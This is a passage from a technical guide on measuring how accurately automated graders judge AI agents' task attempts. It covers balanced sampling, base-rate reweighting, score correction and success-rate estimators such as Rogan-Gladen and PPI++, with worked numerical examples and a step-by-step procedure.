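People can also change their labels after seeing a grader's reasoning. Rosset and colleagues' annotators first judged the 106 Online-Mind2Web attempts on their own, then again after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and explanation. Of the 34 judgments they changed, 31 went from success to failure. The published figures imply that the share of attempts labelled successful fell from about 28% to 16%. The Universal Verifier's measured recall rose from 38% to 65%, although its verdicts stayed the same.

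Some annotators' comments suggest that the grader had caught real mistakes, such as an agent finding the requested information but never giving it to the user. The annotators may also have deferred to the grader. The comparison at two base rates uses the revised labels, which may partly explain why the other graders look lenient on that set.

*AgentRewardBench* may label some failures as successes. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 of its recorded successes and judged eight to be failures under their own guidelines.

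Rosset and colleagues also tested the graders supplied with three benchmarks, using the Universal Verifier's verdicts as reference labels. On Online-Mind2Web, the supplied grader passed 23% of the failures by Fara-7B, a small web agent, and 49% of those by GPT-5. The other two graders also passed a larger share of GPT-5's failures than of Fara-7B's. This resembles the pattern on the Remote Labor Index, where stronger agents' failures were more likely to pass.

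But the Universal Verifier rejects nearly a third of real successes, so it wrongly rejects more attempts by a stronger agent, which succeeds more often. If its error rates on the 106 labelled attempts apply here, about 5% of the Fara-7B attempts it rejected were successes, compared with about 40% of the GPT-5 attempts it rejected. Much of the apparent rise in mistaken passes could therefore be due to errors in the verifier's labels.

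## Balanced sampling and statistical correction

A developer whose evaluation set has few successful tasks can collect more of them or correct for the shortage afterwards. However, the added successes may differ from those the grader will evaluate in use, and the corrections rely on error rates that are hard to estimate from a few labels.

### Ways to balance a set

The quickest way to balance the set is to drop failures. With 50 successes and 200 failures, a developer could keep every success and a random 50 of the failures. The estimate of recall would be no more certain, and the estimate of specificity would be less certain. Collot and colleagues object that dropping failures wastes expensive labels. Balanced accuracy already gives successes and failures equal weight on the full set, so dropping failures is mainly useful for choosing prompt examples or training cases, or when the grader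 is expensive to run.

Running the agent again on the same tasks produces more successes, but mostly on tasks it can already do. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent tried each of 150 tasks eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28, leaving only 45 with both outcomes. About three-quarters of its successes came from tasks it always solved, and more than half of its failures came from tasks it never solved. On a balanced sample of these attempts, a grader could score well just by recognising easy tasks.

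Bhonsle and colleagues gave the agent more turns to reach 21 successes and 21 failures. Extra turns let an agent finish some attempts that would otherwise have run out of turns, but those successes have long logs, which may be harder to grade. A grader can also use length to guess the outcome. *AJ-Bench* reports that successful attempts at computer tasks usually take fewer steps than failed ones, so it deliberately includes some long successes and some short failures.

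A developer can also add easier tasks or a stronger agent. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how these choices affect graders. Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and the same models then graded the solutions. For each problem, the graders judged four correct and four incorrect solutions from each model, where that many existed. Recall still rose steadily from the hardest quarter of the problems to the easiest, while specificity showed no clear trend. When stronger models wrote the solutions, specificity fell substantially and recall rose only slightly.

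Balancing a set with easy successes tends to overstate a grader's recall on hard tasks. Taking the successes from a strong agent and the failures from a weak one tends to overstate specificity, because a weak agent's mistakes are easier to catch. The grader might also learn to recognise which agent did the work.

Balancing successes and failures within each task helps. For its file and database tasks, *AJ-Bench* keeps up to three of each per task. It draws them from several models and converts them to one format to hide differences in style. But it excludes tasks that agents find too difficult, which may remove the successes that graders are most likely to miss.

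The most controlled method is to construct matched cases, as Lù and colleagues did by swapping the instructions of similar recordings, so that a recording's length and style don't reveal the outcome. This takes a lot of work. Reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 mismatched cases, or 15 minutes per case, and confirmed all of them as failures. Of the 850 intended successes, the researchers excluded 327 because reviewers had doubts that could not be resolved, so successes made up 38% of the final set instead of the planned half.

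Some developers deliberately include more failures than successes. *OSReward* (2026), another benchmark for graders of computer tasks, has 1,019 attempts by four families of agents, 43% of them successful. Its hard subset has only 30% successes because the researchers wanted more failures that look like successes.

### What 100 labels can show

The benefit of balanced sampling is easiest to see when the number of labels is fixed. The table gives standard errors for the invented grader with 60% recall and 90% specificity.

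| Labelled attempts | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 successes, 80 failures | 11.0 points | 3.4 points | 5.7 points |
| 50 successes, 50 failures | 6.9 points | 4.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 50 successes, 200 failures | 6.9 points | 2.1 points | 3.6 points |

The standard error of a proportion is √(proportion × (1 − proportion) ÷ number of cases). For a recall of 60% measured on 20 successes, that is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20), or 11.0 percentage points. The standard error of balanced accuracy is half the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of recall and specificity.

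Moving from 20 successes and 80 failures to 50 of each makes specificity slightly less certain but recall much more certain. The balanced set gives a standard error of 4.1 points for balanced accuracy, which would require about 199 labels at the original 20% base rate. The split does not need to be exactly even, since the best one for this grader, 62 successes and 38 failures, would lower the standard error only to 3.9 points.

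This comparison assumes that the developer can pick out successes without having people label every attempt first. That is possible when software tests or known answers supply the labels. If people must judge each attempt, finding 50 successes at a 20% base rate takes about 250 labels, and keeping all 250 gives the smallest errors in the table.

Using the grader's verdicts to choose which attempts to label helps people find successes with less labeling, but it distorts the results unless the developer corrects for how the attempts were chosen. In 1,000 attempts with a 20% success rate, the hypothetical grader passes 200 and rejects 800. If people label 100 from each group, they will find about 60 successes among the passes and 10 among the rejections, compared with about 40 in a random sample of 200. Without a correction, recall appears to be 60 ÷ 70, or 86%, and specificity 90 ÷ 130, or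 69%.

The correction is to count each labelled pass as 2 attempts and each labelled rejection as 8, because that is how many each represents. The estimates then return to 60% and 90%. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, likewise advise weighting labels according to each case's chance of being chosen. The drawback is that recall now depends largely on ten rejected successes, each counted eight times.

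### What balance leaves open

Balanced sampling does not show how trustworthy a pass will be in use. On the set of 21 successes and 21 failures, Bhonsle and colleagues' grader had a recall of 66.7% and a specificity of 57.1%. If those rates stayed the same at other base rates, the results would be:

| | 50% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 61% | 28% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 59% | 58% |
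| Accuracy of an always-no grader | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Reported success rate | 55% | 48% | 44% |

At a base rate of 5%, about 12 of every 13 passes would be mistakes, although the grader's balanced accuracy would still be 62%.

A developer who knows the success rate in use can reweight the balanced set to match it. Successes and failures are each weighted by their share in use divided by their share in the set. For a 20% success rate, successes get a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 and failures get 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. The 14 correct passes then count as 5.6 and the nine mistaken ones as 14.4, so precision is 5.6 ÷ 20, or 28%.

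Reweighting makes the estimate less certain because each failure counts four times as much as a success. The 42 weighted attempts give about as precise an estimate of accuracy as 31 unweighted ones would. Reweighting also cannot correct the estimate if attempts in actual use are harder to grade than those in the balanced set.

### Correcting scores

A grader trained on equal numbers of successes and failures needs a similar correction, but to its scores. If its scores are accurate at a 50% base rate, the odds at another base rate are:

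corrected odds = original odds × (base rate in use ÷ (1 − base rate in use))

At a 20% base rate, the multiplier is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so a score of 0.60 falls to about 0.27. At a 5% base rate, the same score falls to about 0.07. The developer could instead keep the original scores and raise the acceptance threshold. At a 20% base rate, a threshold of 0.8 on the original scores is equivalent to 0.5 on the corrected ones.

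The correction adds a constant to the log-odds of each score, so it does not change the order of the attempts. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a study of medical risk scores, estimates this constant from a small labelled sample by choosing the value that makes the average corrected score equal to the share of positives in that sample. This method does not require knowing the mix of cases in training. The study uses separate cases to set its thresholds and to test the result.

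Two successes in ten are too few to estimate the shift well. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the correction could change a score of 0.60 to anything between about 0.04 and 0.65.

### Estimating the true success rate

Developers can also leave the individual verdicts alone and correct only the total. The method comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on medical screening. It starts from the formula for the reported success rate, which can be rearranged using Youden's J (recall + specificity − 1):

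reported rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × J

Subtracting the first term from both sides and dividing by J gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ J

Suppose the invented grader judges 1,000 unlabelled attempts and passes 300, a rate of 0.30. On a separate labelled set, it accepted 30 of 50 successes (0.60) and rejected 45 of 50 failures (0.90). The estimated true success rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 40%, which is 10 points higher than the grader's pass rate.

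The estimate is less certain than the 1,000 attempts suggest. Lee and colleagues give an interval that combines the uncertainty in all three inputs. Its core is this variance:

variance = [A + (1 − true rate)² × B + (true rate)² × C] ÷ J²

A, B and C are the squared standard errors of the reported rate, specificity and recall. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly so the interval works for small samples. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 22.5% to 55.5%. The uncorrected rate has an interval of only 27% to 33%, which excludes the corrected estimate of 40%. More unlabelled attempts would barely narrow the corrected interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels.

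Lee and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 simulated evaluations for each of 21 true success rates, with 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled cases. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did, except at a few true rates. The corrected intervals were also reliable on human comparisons of six chatbots, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

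The formula can fail when the grader passes few tasks. The invented grader wrongly passes 10% of failures, so a reported success rate of 8% would give an estimate of −4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers make similar points, sets negative estimates to zero. If a grader fails every task, its J is zero and the formula divides by zero.

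*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a related failure in a grader that checked transaction agents' work for faults. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault, and it reported none in one batch. No correction can recover the true fault rate when such a grader reports zero faults, so the developer needs human labels.

### Dividing labels between successes and failures

An even split is not always best for estimating a success rate. In the variance formula, uncertainty about recall counts for little when the true rate is low, because recall affects only the few attempts that succeed. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for graders with high recall and specificity:

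failures ÷ successes = (1 ÷ reported rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − recall)]

They suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind to estimate the error rates, then splitting the rest according to this rule. For the invented grader with a reported rate of 30%, the rule gives 54 failures and 46 successes per 100 labels. If the true success rate were 5%, the grader would report 12.5%, and the rule would give 78 failures and 22 successes.

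The invented grader's recall is too low for the approximation to be accurate, but the full variance formula supports the same conclusion. These are the standard errors of the corrected success rate, ignoring uncertainty in the reported rate:

| True success rate | 20 successes, 80 failures | 50 successes, 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 points | 8.1 points |
| 50% | 11.5 points | 8.1 points |

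A skewed labelled set is worse for measuring the grader's balanced accuracy but can be better for measuring a weak agent's success rate. Even then, an error of 6.5 points is larger than a true success rate of 5%.

For a weak agent, labelling attempts directly may be better than using the grader. Lee and colleagues compared their correction with labelling a random sample of attempts and reporting the share that succeeded. If the grader's recall and specificity are equal, the correction is more precise only when both exceed about 85%, even at a true success rate of 50%. If both are 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than direct labelling.

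### Random labels or balanced labels

Other estimators combine the grader's verdicts with human labels more efficiently. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares several. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the reported success rate on the unlabelled attempts and subtracts the grader's average overstatement on the labelled ones. PPI++, a refinement, gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Another method estimates the shares of passed and rejected attempts that truly succeeded, then applies those shares to the unlabelled attempts. With pass-or-fail verdicts and large samples, this method is as precise as PPI++.

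In a test on human votes between pairs of chatbots, the researchers labelled 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons and computed 90% intervals. The graders were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and the method based on shares, and 35 to 44 points wide with ordinary PPI. With Rogan-Gladen they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information.

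These more efficient methods require the labelled attempts to be a random sample of the attempts in use. A deliberately balanced set breaks that requirement. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 20% of attempts, and the invented grader also reports 20%. The estimates from 100 labels would be:

| Method | Random sample (20 successes, 80 failures) | Balanced sample (50 and 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 20% | 20% |
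| PPI | 20% | 35% |
| Success shares among passes and rejections | 20% | 42% |

On the balanced sample, the grader passes 35% of attempts although 50% succeeded. PPI treats the 15-point difference as the grader's underestimate of success and adds it to the reported 20%. The last method is wrong because success is more common among both passes and rejections in the balanced sample. Rogan-Gladen is unaffected because it uses only recall and specificity, which are the same at any base rate for the invented grader.

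Landesberg and Narayan tested this difference on real data. Their method learns to convert a grader's continuous scores into estimates of the human labels. They kept the share of positives in the test set at about 51% and varied it in the labelled set from 30% to 70%. On average, the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed within 0.7 points of the truth, while their method was 14 points too low at one extreme and 14 points too high at the other. When the two sets had the same share of positives, however, their method's typical error was 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen.

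The choice of correction therefore depends on how the developer selected the labelled attempts. PPI++ suits a random sample, while Rogan-Gladen is safer for a balanced one, unless the developer knows how likely each attempt was to be chosen and can weight the labels to correct for the selection.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers another method for small random samples. They note that Rogan-Gladen is sensitive to noisy estimates of the grader's error rates when labels are scarce. Their method estimates the success rate and the error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the labels. This adds some bias but lowers random error. The method reduced average squared error by up to 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also divided the cases by the grader's confidence.

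### Error rates borrowed from another agent

The Rogan-Gladen correction accounts for a change in the base rate, but not for a change in the grader's recall or specificity. Suppose a developer measures the hypothetical grader's specificity as 90% on one agent, but it is only 80% on a newer agent whose failures look more convincing. If recall is 60% on both agents and the newer agent succeeds on 20% of tasks, the grader marks 28% of them as successes. Correcting with the old specificity gives (0.28 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.90 − 1), or 36%, which is twice as far from the true rate as the uncorrected figure.

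Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that such changes are likely, because stronger models' errors are harder to detect. A low J makes the problem worse, because the formula divides any mismatch by J.

Fiedler shows how badly this can distort a comparison. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large, the grader, had a much lower J on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

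| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared error rates made the incorrect estimate larger, and its interval still excluded zero. Measuring the rates separately removed this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead.

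On mathematics questions, the grader's J was higher and did not differ reliably between the two models. Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, but the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates estimated it at −8.9 points, with an interval that again excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats J as a warning sign, but a reassuring value doesn't prove that the correction is safe. He recommends reporting recall, specificity and J with intervals for each model, reporting the difference in J between models, and weakening the claim when these look poor.

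Correction can also show that a comparison is inconclusive. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer's results differed by 11.3 points between two experimental conditions. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to each condition separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

### A procedure for ten attempts with two successes

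If a team's grader accepts one of the two successes and rejects seven of the eight failures, its accuracy is 80%, the same as if it had rejected everything.

1. **Report the counts.** Write "one of two successes accepted, seven of eight failures rejected" instead of a single score. The exact 95% interval for recall is 1% to 99%, and for specificity it is 47% to nearly 100%.

2. **Check the labels.** Have a second person judge all ten attempts without seeing the grader's verdicts. One changed label could halve the number of successes or add half as many again.

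3. **Use the ten attempts only to find faults.** Read the rejected success and the accepted failure, and check whether the grader saw the evidence it needed. Do not choose a threshold or compare versions on this set. Judge each attempt in a new conversation, and avoid filling the prompt with failed examples.

4. **Decide what the grader is for.** Selecting training data requires high precision at the base rate in use. Comparing agents requires a high J that is similar for each agent. To estimate one weak agent's success rate, labelling a random sample may be enough.

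5. **Collect at least ten successes and ten failures as a pilot.** If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, eight more successes will take about 40 more attempts. Use new tasks where possible, and try to get both outcomes on each task. If the agent almost never succeeds, add other agents or have people complete some of the tasks. Keep the extra failures, and record how each attempt was chosen.

6. **Set aside a test set.** Put all attempts at the same task on the same side of the split. Revise the grader and choose its threshold on one side, then freeze it and run it once on the other. For an expected recall of 80%, the test side needs about 61 successes to estimate recall to within ten points.

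7. **Report the results at the base rate in use.** Give recall, specificity and balanced accuracy with intervals. Then calculate precision and the expected reported rate for the share of attempts likely to succeed. If that share is uncertain, show several values.

8. **Correct the success rate only when the labels allow it.** Use PPI++ with a random labelled sample and Rogan-Gladen with a balanced one. With the original ten labels and 300 passes in 1,000 new attempts, Rogan-Gladen would estimate 47%, but Lee and colleagues' interval would run from 0% to 100%. If the interval is still too wide after collecting more labels, report the success rate from a random human-labelled sample.

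9. **Check the grader again for each new agent.** Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per system to test whether an old correction still works. If recall or specificity has changed, measure both again before comparing the agents.
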